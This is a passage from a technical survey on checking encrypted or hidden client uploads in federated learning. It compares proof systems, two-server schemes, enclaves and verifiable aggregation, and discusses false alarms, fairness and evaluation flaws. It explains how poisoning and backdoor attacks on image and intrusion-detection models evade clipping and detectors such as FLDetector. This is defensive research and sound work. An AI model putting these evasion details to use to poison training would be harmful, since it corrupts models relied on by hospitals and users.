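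Some checking is still possible when the server cannot read uploads, but the client itself, the other clients, a second server or a sealed piece of hardware has to do part of it.

### What a length limit guarantees

Most systems for hidden uploads first restore the clip bound $C$, because an upload's length is one of the easiest properties to prove. As with ordinary clipping, 10 malicious clients among 1,000 equally weighted ones can then shift the average by at most $0.01C$ per round, even if they cooperate and know every honest upload.

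These shifts can add up over many rounds. If the server adds the plain average to the model each time, the malicious clients can move the model by at most

$$\text{malicious share} \times \text{rounds} \times C.$$

If 0.01% of phones are malicious, they could move a keyboard model by a total of $0.3C$ over 3,000 rounds of training. Ten malicious clients in 1,000 could move a model by $C$ in 100 rounds. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital could move it by $10C$ in 100 rounds.

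An attack can succeed with a small shift to the model if honest clients have no reason to correct movement in that direction. Suppose 1,000 clients each send an upload of length $C$, and the honest uploads point in unrelated directions in a model with a million parameters. Along any one direction, a typical honest upload has a component of only $0.001C$, and these components partly cancel, leaving about $0.00003C$ in the average. Ten malicious clients that all push in the same direction add $0.01C$ to the average, about 300 times as much.

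Lycklama and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits and small photographs, using 30 and 40 clients per round respectively, one of them malicious. Without a length limit, the malicious client could insert a backdoor in a single round. Limits of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs prevented this, even against three attacks that took the limit into account.

An attacker who took part in every round could still succeed if the backdoor affected rare inputs. For sevens written in the European style, attack success reached 50% after 75 rounds. The photograph model took about 500 rounds to reach the same level. The limit doesn't stop this because a model learns honest but unusual handwriting in much the same way, from a few clients over many rounds. When the backdoor affected common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, honest clients kept correcting the model and attack success stayed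 below 10%.

Lycklama and colleagues consider such a persistent attack unlikely because an attacker would need to control over 1% of the clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system, to be selected often enough. That is a good argument for phones, but if ten hospitals all take part in every round, an attacker who controls one of them is always included.

Honest uploads also get shorter as training converges, so a fixed limit becomes too loose. One of RoFL's remedies is to set the limit at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that clients report. A minority of false reports can't move the median far, so clients don't have to prove their reports, but the reports reveal every honest client's upload length to the server.

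### Proofs from the clients

RoFL makes each client prove that its hidden upload respects the limit. It relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes: a client cannot change the number inside, and nobody else can read it. The commitment to a number $w$ is $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's secret mask. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them:

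$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

A round then works as follows:

1. The client rounds each parameter to a small whole number and sends a commitment to it.
2. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a hidden value meets a condition and reveals nothing else about the value. In this case, the proof shows that every parameter lies within an allowed range.
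3. To limit the ordinary length, the client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to no more than $C^2$.
4. The server discards uploads with invalid proofs and multiplies the other commitments together. Secure aggregation gives it the sum of the masks, which it removes to obtain the sum of the uploads.

Step 3 is unsafe without step 2 because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 100, which becomes 0, so a client could send 10 and still appear to satisfy a limit of 50 on the sum of squares. The range check in step 2 prevents this by rejecting anything above 7.

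RoFL keeps uploads private even if the server breaks the rules and cooperates with some clients, but the sum is correct only if the server follows the protocol. The server learns only the sum and which proofs failed.

The main obstacle is the computing time and data that the proofs require. Lycklama and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds to create a proof that each of 8,192 parameters was within a set range, and 0.57 seconds to check it, on a 16-processor cloud machine. The client had to send about 1.6 MB, roughly 50 times the size of an unprotected upload. If time and data grow in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a million parameters would require 11 minutes of computation and 190 MB from each client per round. Checking 1,000 clients would take the same kind of machine about 19 hours. Limiting the ordinary (Euclidean) length of each update requires even more resources.

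RoFL can reduce this in several ways. The server can check a random sample of the parameters, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If 1% of a client's parameters break the limit, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about once in 23,000 attempts. But if only one parameter in a million is too large, a sample of that size misses it 99.9% of the time. Sampling also doesn't work for the ordinary length, because one unchecked parameter is enough to make the sum of squares wrap around. For that case, RoFL can train fewer parameters. The server can also check the proofs while clients train the next round, and go back a round if it finds a violation.

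*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) reduces communication much further by using one commitment for the whole upload instead of one per parameter. Its checks add about 10% to what a client sends. A client can process 250,000 parameters of 16 bits each in under 80 seconds. One version can only detect cheating and abandon the round, but another identifies the cheating clients and removes them.

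If the server can only abandon the round when it detects an invalid upload, one malicious client can stop training altogether by sending an invalid upload every time, as Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL*. EIFFeL removes invalid uploads by having the clients check one another, using *secret sharing*. To hide the number 7, for example, a client can choose a random line that passes through 7 at $x = 0$, such as $7 + 3x$, and give three other clients its values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the 7, but one alone learns nothing about it, provided the arithmetic is modular. With a curve of higher degree, more clients must cooperate to recover the number.

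1. Each client splits its upload, along with a proof that it is valid, among all the other clients.
2. The other clients check their shares of the proof and report the results to the server.
3. The server combines the reports using an error-correcting code, which gives the right answer even if some clients lie.
4. The clients add up their shares of the valid uploads, and the server reconstructs only the total.

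EIFFeL can check any rule made up of additions and multiplications with public constants, such as a length limit or a comparison with a public reference. It cannot compare an upload with other hidden uploads. Its error-correction formula allows up to 32 malicious clients out of 100, or two hospitals out of ten. If those clients work with the server, they can learn the sum of the honest uploads but not any individual upload.

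With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit-recognition model in 2.4 seconds per round and matched the accuracy of training without poisoning. But Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *ByzSFL* that EIFFeL's total communication grows with the square of the number of clients. With a million parameters and four bytes per share, each of ten hospitals would send the others 36 MB per round, while each of 1,000 phones would send 4 GB. EIFFeL is therefore a reasonable choice for hospitals but not for phones.

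### Two servers that do not share data

Proofs take much less computation if clients can trust two servers not to collude. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) splits each number into two random parts, one for each server. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, a client can split 7 into 62 and 45, because their sum, 107, equals 7 modulo 100. Each server adds up the parts it received from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the clients' numbers.

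The client also splits a short proof that its upload is valid, and the servers exchange a few numbers to check it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, whose system builds on this type of proof, give the chance that an invalid upload passes as at most

$$\frac{2M-2}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

where $M$ is the number of multiplications in the test and $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the arithmetic can represent. For a million squares and 128-bit numbers, this is about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. The guarantee requires both servers to check honestly. One dishonest server could let a bad upload through, but it could not read an upload without the other server's part.

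Independent servers seem easier to arrange than some researchers suggest. Lycklama and colleagues consider them hard to arrange, and Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Defense*, call the assumption impractical. But during the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from exposure-notification apps in the United States. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group ran one server and the National Institutes of Health ran the other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has since developed the Distributed Aggregation Protocol around this kind of check.

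These uses mostly involve counts and short lists, while a model upload contains far more values. Earlier two-server methods for proving that an upload's Euclidean norm was within an exact limit made uploads 16 to 32 times as large. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) cut the increase to a few percent for vectors with many entries.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies the two-server approach to federated learning. The clients supply the special random numbers the servers need for their joint calculation, because generating them together would be slow for the servers. The servers check that the numbers are valid, and uploads remain private if at least one server is honest. ELSA ran up to 305 times as fast as RoFL. Protecting privacy against a server that breaks the rules, and not only against one that follows them but tries to learn what the uploads contain, added 7%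 to 25% to the running time.

An operator that already works with an independent partner should probably consider this approach first. But the partner has to be independent in practice. Two servers run by different departments of the same company offer little protection.

### Similarity on encrypted uploads

A length limit says nothing about direction. Some systems therefore use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them. Dual Defense uses it to compute a similarity score for each client:

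1. Each client scales its model to length 1, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server takes the last layer of each encrypted model, adds noise, and computes its dot product with the last layer of the previous global model.
3. It sends the encrypted scores to the clients, which decrypt them and vote to keep those above the average.
4. The server follows the majority vote and combines the chosen models, still encrypted. The clients decrypt the result.

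All clients must be able to decrypt the same scores, so they share one secret key. If even one client gives this key to the server, the server can read everyone's uploads. The design also assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and that the server follows the rules.

Xu, Gao and colleagues tested a network with 225,000 parameters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten clients per round and 30% of all clients malicious. Dual Defense lost little accuracy under three attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. A round on MNIST took about 12.4 seconds, compared with 10.3 without encryption.

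The scores should be checked more closely before anyone adopts this test. The noise in step 2 is meant to stop clients from learning about one another, and detection still worked at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With a sensitivity of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, that setting requires noise of about 480 on each parameter. Independent noise of that size for each client would swamp the scores, which lie between −1 and 1. However, the published formula uses the same noise for every client in a round. If the software does too, all the scores shift by the same amount, which would explain why detection still works but would also let clients see the exact differences between scores.

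Comparing whole models can also miss a reversed upload. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), an honest client changes it to (10, 1), and a malicious client sends (10, −1). Both uploads have a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the global model. The experiments show that the test can still work in some cases, but an operator would do better to compare each client's change to the model with a trusted reference.

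In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own FLTrust score, which compares its update with one that the server computes from clean data. The client also proves that it calculated the score correctly for the upload it encrypted. The server then only has to add encrypted numbers, so it can use a much faster type of encryption. The design splits the aggregation between two servers. Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL runs about 100 times as fast as comparable systems.

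Nie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, use a similar proof with one server. Each client proves that its model is close enough to the server's reference in both direction and distance. The proof itself is sound in principle, but the masking is weak. All clients add the *same* secret mask $r$, so the server can subtract one masked model from another:

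$$(w_1 + r) - (w_2 + r) = w_1 - w_2.$$

Nie and colleagues assume that the server does not cooperate with malicious clients. Even under this assumption, the server learns the exact difference between any two clients' models. If it also controlled one client, it would learn the mask and could read every model.

Clients that calculate their own scores must know the reference, so an attacker can tell whether an upload will pass before sending it. An ordinary FLTrust server can keep the reference secret.

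### Tests on overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing, which laboratories use to screen many blood samples with few tests. The server runs secure aggregation separately for several overlapping groups of clients and tests each group's sum. If the sums look bad for every group a client belongs to, that client is probably the cause.

For example, nine hospitals can form a grid:

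| | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A | B | C |
| **Group 2** | D | E | F |
| **Group 3** | G | H | I |

If only groups 2 and 6 fail, hospital F is the likely culprit. The server has used six tests to narrow nine hospitals down to one without seeing any individual upload. But if A and E are both faulty, groups 1, 2, 4 and 5 fail, and B and D look just as suspicious. More groups or another round with a different grid would help tell them apart.

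The server can run almost any test on a group's sum, including accuracy on clean data. A bad upload also stands out more among three hospitals than among nine. But each sum covers only three hospitals, so two of them could work with the server to uncover the third's upload. Even without such cooperation, a server that sees the sum for A, B and C and the sum for A and B can subtract the second from the first to get C's upload. No combination of sums in the grid above isolates a single hospital, but an operator should verify this for any other arrangement.

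Group sums also require more distributed noise. If the combined noise from nine hospitals has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise from three has only $0.58\sigma$. To give each group's sum the full noise, every hospital has to add more, which raises the noise on the overall sum to $1.73\sigma$. A full privacy calculation also has to account for each upload appearing in two group sums.

### Inspection inside a hardware enclave

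A trusted execution environment, or enclave, avoids most of the difficult mathematics. Clients encrypt their uploads so that only a particular program inside the enclave can read them. Before sending anything, the client's software gets a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies this program. The program can run any test designed for readable uploads, then add noise and release only the result.

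Google's keyboard system, described earlier, already uses an enclave this way, though for training data instead of uploads. The output of a check also needs protection, because an operator who learns which clients the enclave rejected learns something about their data. The privacy calculation has to include this.

With enclaves, clients have to trust the chip maker, the program and the people with access to the machine. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) avoids enclaves because they require trust in vendors and are open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use.

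In October 2025, researchers also published three physical attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with access to the machine places a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs about $50 to $1,000. Together, the attacks affected server enclaves from Intel and AMD. Some exposed the keys that sign the hardware's statements, so a fake enclave could pass as a real one. The manufacturers say their designs are not meant to protect against attackers with physical access.

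This exclusion is awkward for federated learning, because the person with the easiest access to the machine may work for the operator the enclave is meant to keep out. A group of hospitals can reduce the risk by using a data centre that neither the coordinator nor any hospital controls. If the operator runs its own data centre, clients depend on its locks and internal controls as well as the hardware.

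### Proving that the server applied its own filter

Most of these designs check whether a client followed the rules. A dishonest server could also drop an inconvenient hospital's upload or ignore the result of its own test. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to prove that a server has filtered and averaged the uploads correctly. In this design the server *can* read every upload. The other clients and outside auditors can check its work without reading the uploads.

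1. Each client scales its model to a standard length and publishes commitments to the parameters and to the original length on a board from which nobody can delete anything. It gives the values themselves to the aggregator.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled models and measures the cosine similarity of each one to the total.
3. It accepts the models whose similarity reaches a public threshold. For each client, it publishes a commitment to 1 if it accepted the model or 0 if it did not.
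4. It multiplies each model by this hidden 1 or 0, restores the original lengths, averages the accepted models and publishes a proof of every step.

Only the aggregator knows how many models it rejected and which ones. It keeps this secret partly because an attacker that learned after each round whether it had passed could adjust its uploads until they stayed just above the threshold. A rejection can also be sensitive, since it suggests that a hospital's data are unusual. The aggregator can still investigate a hospital whose scanner seems to be failing.

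Hiding the number of accepted models complicates even the final division. If the hidden total for one parameter is $S$ and the hidden number of accepted models is $m$, the aggregator publishes a rounded average $z$ and proves that

$$|mz - S| \le \frac{m}{2}.$$

For a total of 17 over five models, the answer 3 passes because 15 is within 2.5 of 17.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it takes fairly little computation to prove. The median and Krum require sorting or many comparisons, which would make the proofs much larger. They tested six attacks on overall accuracy, with between 10% and 40% of clients malicious. Compared with training without an attack, their method lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, about the same as the coordinate-wise median, which lost 2.8, and outsiders can verify their method. Their earlier filter lost only 1.8 points,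 but its steps are too complex to prove efficiently. None of the attacks was a backdoor, and because the test compares whole models, it may miss small changes, like Dual Defense.

Their prototype took minutes at the small scale they measured. The next table gives their estimates for larger systems, based on operation counts.

| Clients | Parameters | Creating the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
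| 100 | 100,000 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The estimates leave out an optional proof that each client scaled its model correctly. Without that proof, an aggregator and a client could agree to accept a wrongly scaled model. At the largest size, creating the proof would take each client another 2.6 minutes, and checking would take another 28 minutes. Ten hospitals that train once a day would easily have time for this, and they might accept a coordinator that can read their uploads as long as they can check its work.

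### Why noise and length proofs conflict

A length proof works well for a clipped upload, but with distributed noise, each client adds its share of the noise before hiding the result. Suppose 1,000 clients train a model with a million parameters, and both $C$ and the total noise scale $\sigma$ are 1. Each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.032 per coordinate. Its total length is

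$$0.032 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 32.$$

As with local noise, the server must raise the limit to allow for the noise, so a malicious client that leaves out its noise can send a signal 32 times as long as intended. Ten such clients could move the average by $0.32C$ per round instead of $0.01C$. If only ten clients took part in total and the total noise stayed the same, each could send a signal 316 times as long as intended.

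The remedy is for the client to prove the clipping and the noise separately. The client commits to its clipped upload $u$ and its noise $e$, and proves that $u$ has norm at most $C$. Multiplying the two commitments gives a commitment to $u + e$, so the server can confirm that the client used both in its noisy upload. The client must also prove that it drew $e$ at random, because otherwise it could hide a large malicious signal in the noise.

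A statistical test of $e$ is not enough because, as explained earlier, a vector can pass it and still point strongly in a chosen direction. In this example, such a vector could reach about 25 clip bounds in that direction, only slightly less than the 32 possible without the test.

A stronger method has the client and the server choose the noise together. The client first commits to a secret random number, and then the server announces another. A public formula turns the two numbers into noise, so the client cannot choose the noise and the server cannot predict it. The client must also prove that it applied the formula correctly. Lycklama and colleagues rejected a similar proof for masks because proving that a short seed was correctly expanded into a long random vector takes too much computation.

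*Interactive Proofs for Differentially Private Counting* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) generates the noise from coin flips instead. The client commits to secret flips, and public flips then determine which of them to reverse. The sum of 1,024 such flips has a standard deviation of 16, and it is easy to prove that this noise was generated correctly. The method is practical for publishing a few counts, but a model with a million parameters would need about a billion flips.

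Checking is much simpler if the clients don't add the noise. In Clover, a system by Xu, Zheng and Hua, three servers add it instead. Each client keeps only its largest changes, such as the top 0.5%, and splits them among the servers so that no single server can read them or see which parameters changed. Each server adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/\sqrt{2}$. If one server subtracts its noise, the other two still provide the full $\sigma C$. With all three, the standard deviation is about 22% higher than necessary.

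The servers check one another's noise without revealing it. To check the first server, the second adds fresh noise from the same distribution, and the third receives only the total and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether its values follow the expected distribution. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm stops the protocol. With three independent checks per round, false alarms would stop about one round in seven even if all the servers were honest, so a real system should use a much lower false-alarm rate. Like a statistical test of a client's noise, this test can also miss noise that points in a harmful direction.

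On MNIST, with a network of 431,080 parameters and ten clients per round, protection against a cheating server increased the servers' running time from about 8 seconds to 28. For an 11-million-parameter image model, the running time rose from 3 minutes to 11. Clover reached about 97% accuracy on MNIST, close to the accuracy with central noise and no secret sharing. However, the tests set $\delta$ to 0.01, which is far too high for a serious privacy guarantee.

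Clover checks the servers, but each client clips its own upload, so an operator would still need a length proof like those in Prio or ELSA. Because the clients add no noise, that proof can enforce the original limit of $C$ instead of $32C$.

### Choosing between the methods

For millions of phones, a length proof with one or two servers is the most realistic choice. Ten hospitals have more options because they can exchange data with one another and run slower proofs. The table summarises what each method offers.

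| Method | What it checks | Whom clients have to trust | What it reveals besides the result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Length | Enough other clients | Failed proofs, and lengths if clients report them | 5.5 seconds per client for 8,192 parameters |
| ACORN | Length | Enough other clients | That somebody cheated, or who did | Under 80 seconds per client for 250,000 parameters |
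| EIFFeL | Length, or similarity to a public reference | About two thirds of the clients | Which uploads failed | 2.4 seconds per round with 100 clients |
| Prio, ELSA | Length and other simple rules | At least one of two servers | Which uploads failed | ELSA is up to 305 times as fast as RoFL |
| Dual Defense | Similarity to the previous model | Every client, to keep the shared key from the server | Similarity scores, to all clients | About 20% more time per round |
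| ByzSFL | Similarity to an update from clean data | Two separate servers | The reference update, to all clients | About 100 times as fast as comparable systems |
| FedGT | Sums over small groups | Enough clients in each group | Each group's sum | One secure aggregation per group |
| Enclave | Anything | The chip maker, the program and whoever can reach the machine | Whatever side channels expose | Little extra computation |
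| End-to-end verifiable aggregation | Similarity to the average model, and the aggregator's work | The aggregator, with every upload | Nothing further to outsiders | An estimated 30 minutes of proving for 1,000 clients and a million parameters |
| Clover | The servers' calculations and noise | At least two of three servers | Nothing further to a single server | 28 seconds per round for 431,080 parameters |

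## Setting the threshold, testing the check and acting on alarms

Suppose a server receives 1,000 uploads in a round and one of them is malicious. A test that catches 95% of malicious uploads and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will probably find it. It will also flag about 50 honest clients, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of uploads is malicious, $D$ is the detection rate and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

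$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more attackers. The table shows this trade-off for the same 1,000 uploads, assuming that honest and malicious scores follow normal distributions of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of catching the malicious upload | Honest uploads flagged per round | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 50 | 1.9% |
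| 1% | 83% | 10 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 0.1 | 77% |

### What to do with a weak alarm

At the 5% setting, the server discards about 53 honest uploads for every malicious one. That is worthwhile only if a malicious upload does more than 53 times as much harm as an honest one does good. An unclipped malicious upload could easily do that much harm, but clipping prevents any upload from outweighing the others by its length. A large system can therefore usually clip every upload and exclude only the most extreme ones. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that developers make this comparison explicitly, and notes that a wrongly accused client may lose its reputation, payments and a place in future projects.

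The server can also wait for repeated flags before acting on a client. If the same 1,000 clients take part in three rounds and errors are independent across rounds, the check flags an average of 0.12 honest clients all three times. It flags the malicious client all three times with 86% probability, so 87% of these alarms are correct.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Suppose 30 of the honest clients have unusual data and the test flags each of them 80% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 5%, but about 15 of those clients get three flags in a row, and only 5% of the triple alarms are right. Requiring repeated flags protects honest clients that are flagged by chance, but not those whose data are always unusual.

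A pilot run without attackers can set the threshold if it is large enough. If a test raises no false alarms on $n$ independent honest uploads, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 uploads. Ten hospitals need 300 rounds to produce that many, and those uploads aren't independent, since each hospital keeps sending similar ones. It makes more sense to give each hospital its own threshold, based on its history, and have a person review the alarms.

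### How uneven data causes false alarms

Most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest uploads cluster around a common average. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), honest uploads point in different directions when each client holds only some of the classes. Krum may then switch between groups of honest clients or choose a malicious upload that lies between them.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues indicates how much accuracy defences can lose when clients' data is uneven. They divided handwritten digits among clients evenly and then unevenly, and tested seven backdoor and mislabelling attacks. With a plain average, accuracy averaged 95.2% on the even split and 94.7% on the uneven one. It fell from 97.0% to 88.5% with FLAME, from 94.5% to 75.7% with Krum, and from 95.4% to 74.9% with the median. Since the plain average lost only 0.5 points, the defences probably caused most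 of the larger drops by discarding honest information. When clients trained locally before uploading, as in FederatedAveraging, accuracy still fell by 10 points with Krum and 6 with the median.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warned that a server might mistake users with rare data for sources of noise. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), Touat and colleagues later showed that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups.

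Overall accuracy can hide this harm. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* reports F1 scores for a rare class. A score of 1 means the model finds every case of that class without false positives.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 score for the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 84% | 0.72 |
| Attack, plain average | 68% | 0.03 |
| Attack, robust aggregation | 77% | 0.39 |
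| Attack, robust aggregation and noise | 65% | 0.12 |

Robust aggregation helped the rare class here because the attack had harmed it even more. Adding noise then lowered accuracy by 12 points, but it lowered the F1 score by more than two thirds. An operator who saw only the accuracy column might think the last system was worse than no defence, although it recognised the rare class four times as well.

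In a small group of hospitals, the operator should check which ones the defense against bad uploads puts at a disadvantage. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studies this question using real hospital datasets, and points out that Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one bad one, so it can't protect a group of four hospitals. Weighting hospitals by their number of records makes safety depend on how much data the bad hospitals hold, so one compromised hospital with 60% of the records can outweigh all the others.

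The paper also separates the damage done by an attack from the loss of the compromised hospital's honest data. An operator can do this by training a model without that hospital. Suppose accuracy is 90% with all hospitals, 82% without the largest one and 78% when the largest one is malicious. A perfect filter could then recover only four of the twelve lost points, because the other eight come from losing the hospital's honest data.

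Several remedies try to protect clients with rare data:

- *FedPCA* (2025) tries to distinguish rare data from wrong labels. The server receives two numbers from each client: its error and a measure of how widely its data are spread. A high error with a low spread suggests rare data, while an error that is unexpectedly high for the spread suggests wrong labels. This is useful for finding faults, but a malicious client could send false numbers.
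- *Bucketing* averages uploads in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum, so that unusual honest clients stand out less. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark it did worst of all 17 defences against attacks on overall accuracy. One likely reason is that a bad upload spoils its whole group. If 20% of clients are malicious, about 36% of random pairs contain at least one.
- Islam and colleagues (2025), in *FairEquityFL*, suspend suspicious clients temporarily instead of banning them. They accept that this gives some clients less opportunity to take part.

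Comparing a client with its own past and clipping instead of excluding seem safer starting points.

### A test procedure

A realistic test should reproduce the deployment as closely as possible, including the parts that make the check's job harder.

1. **Divide the data as real clients would.** The best option is data that already belong to separate people or hospitals. Otherwise, researchers often draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the split is. Khan and colleagues compared this with another common method, in which groups of clients hold nearly identical data. With the most uneven version of each, accuracy without an attack was similar, at 86% and 84%. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean reached only 59% on the Dirichlet split but 75% on the other.
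2. **Choose clients at random in each round if the real system does.** Many studies instead put a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate how unrealistic this can be. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker needs to control about 70 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.
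3. **Turn on the noise, clipping and encryption.** In the experiment with the rare class, the advantage of robust aggregation shrank once ε fell below about 10. If the deployed server will see only encrypted scores or sums, the test should use only those too.
4. **Run the system without attackers.** This measures the false-alarm rate for each group of clients and how much accuracy the check costs. Then add likely faults, such as blurred scans or uploads that contain only zeros.
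5. **Add attackers who know the check.** They should know the rule and its threshold, and the test should include several shares of malicious clients.
6. **Repeat every run with different random seeds.** A seed determines the starting model, the data split and the choice of clients.
7. **Report retention rates for malicious and honest uploads separately,** along with accuracy for each class and each client.

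Tusar and Sazid (2026) show in *When Does Trust Help?* why the number of seeds matters. They tested backdoor defences for systems that detect network intrusions, with ten clients and usually two attackers. In a pilot with three seeds, their own filter, RepGuard, showed a large and statistically significant advantage on one dataset, but the advantage disappeared with six seeds. In another test with six seeds, attack success averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 31 points, so a single run could have been very misleading.

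Some earlier tests gave the defence information it would not have in practice. When RepGuard was given the exact feature that triggered the backdoor, attack success fell from 49% to 12%. The server's clean data should likewise be separate from the clients' data and the final test set.

An informed attacker can evade FLDetector, which predicts each upload from a client's earlier ones. Khan and colleagues tested it against malicious clients whose uploads stayed close to the server's predictions. On MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed every malicious client under both training algorithms. It also removed 45% of the honest clients under the slower algorithm and 1% under the other, FederatedAveraging.

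An adaptive attack that fails is weaker evidence, because a better attacker might still find a way through. Tusar and Sazid's attacker tried to look normal to RepGuard and did no better than an ordinary one, with a success rate of 39% compared with 40%.

### Why attack success alone misleads

A filter that discards every upload produces a low attack success rate because the model learns nothing, including the backdoor. Less extreme versions of this problem appear in real results. On one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, attack success was 33% with a plain average and about 100% with every defence. The undefended model had the lower rate only because it was too weak a classifier to learn the backdoor well.

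Another example from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients with similar uploads. When digit data was divided unevenly among clients, FoolsGold reduced average attack success from 76% to 36%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 25%. Retention rates show such failures directly. In the noise experiments described earlier, they also showed that Krum was keeping malicious uploads and discarding honest ones.

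A backdoor's success rate in the last round can also mislead, because a backdoor may appear and then fade as honest clients keep training. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds. If the success rate alternates between 10% and 90%, the final round shows only one of those values, while the last 10% of rounds have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 points. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on the main task. In one of their tests, a backdoor became highly successful just as that accuracy collapsed, which any operator would notice.

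### What published evaluations get wrong

Khan and colleagues began cataloguing evaluation flaws in a 2023 workshop paper, with one defence as a case study. Their 2025 survey covered 50 papers and tested how much six common evaluation choices matter.

| Choice | Share of papers | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | About 30% | With a trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
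| Giving clients similar data | About 50% | As data became more uneven, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% |
| Using a slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack on MNIST cost 15 points with the slow algorithm and 2 with a faster one |
| Ignoring large groups of devices | 76% | With hundreds of thousands of clients, an attack by fewer than 2% had no effect on a plain average |
| Testing only simple attacks | About 40% | FLDetector worked perfectly in simple tests on MNIST but missed every informed attacker |
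| Omitting results for individual clients | 96% | After an attack, most clients had lower accuracy than the overall figure |

Some of these choices make a defence look better than it is, and others exaggerate the danger. For example, a slow algorithm gives attackers more rounds to do damage, so a defence may appear more necessary than it really is.

Unequal class sizes can also reverse a comparison of robustness. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. After an attack, the model trained on this reduced dataset had an overall accuracy of 48%, compared with 43% for a model trained on the full dataset, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was only 27%.

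Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers 2,040 combinations of attacks, defences and settings. The next table gives averages for some of the defences. The first two columns show accuracy under attacks that manipulate uploads to damage the whole model, and the others show results for backdoors and mislabelled data on MNIST.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor and label attacks: success | Backdoor and label attacks: accuracy |
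|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% | 90% |
| Clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 92% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 89% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 90% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 88% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 87% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 95% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 94% |

FLTrust did best overall, but it also had clean data on the server. These averages weight every attack equally, while a real attacker would choose the one that works, so an operator should also look up the worst result for the chosen defence. All clients took part in every round, so the results apply better to hospitals than to phones.

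Tusar and Sazid's results are much less favourable to FLTrust. On their main dataset, a backdoor whose trigger strongly changed the input succeeded 93% of the time with FLTrust, compared with 95% with a plain average. On a different dataset, FLTrust reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 59%. RepGuard could suppress a weak trigger but not a strong one. With the weak trigger, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% with a plain average. With properly calculated record-level noise at ε = 0.32, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time.

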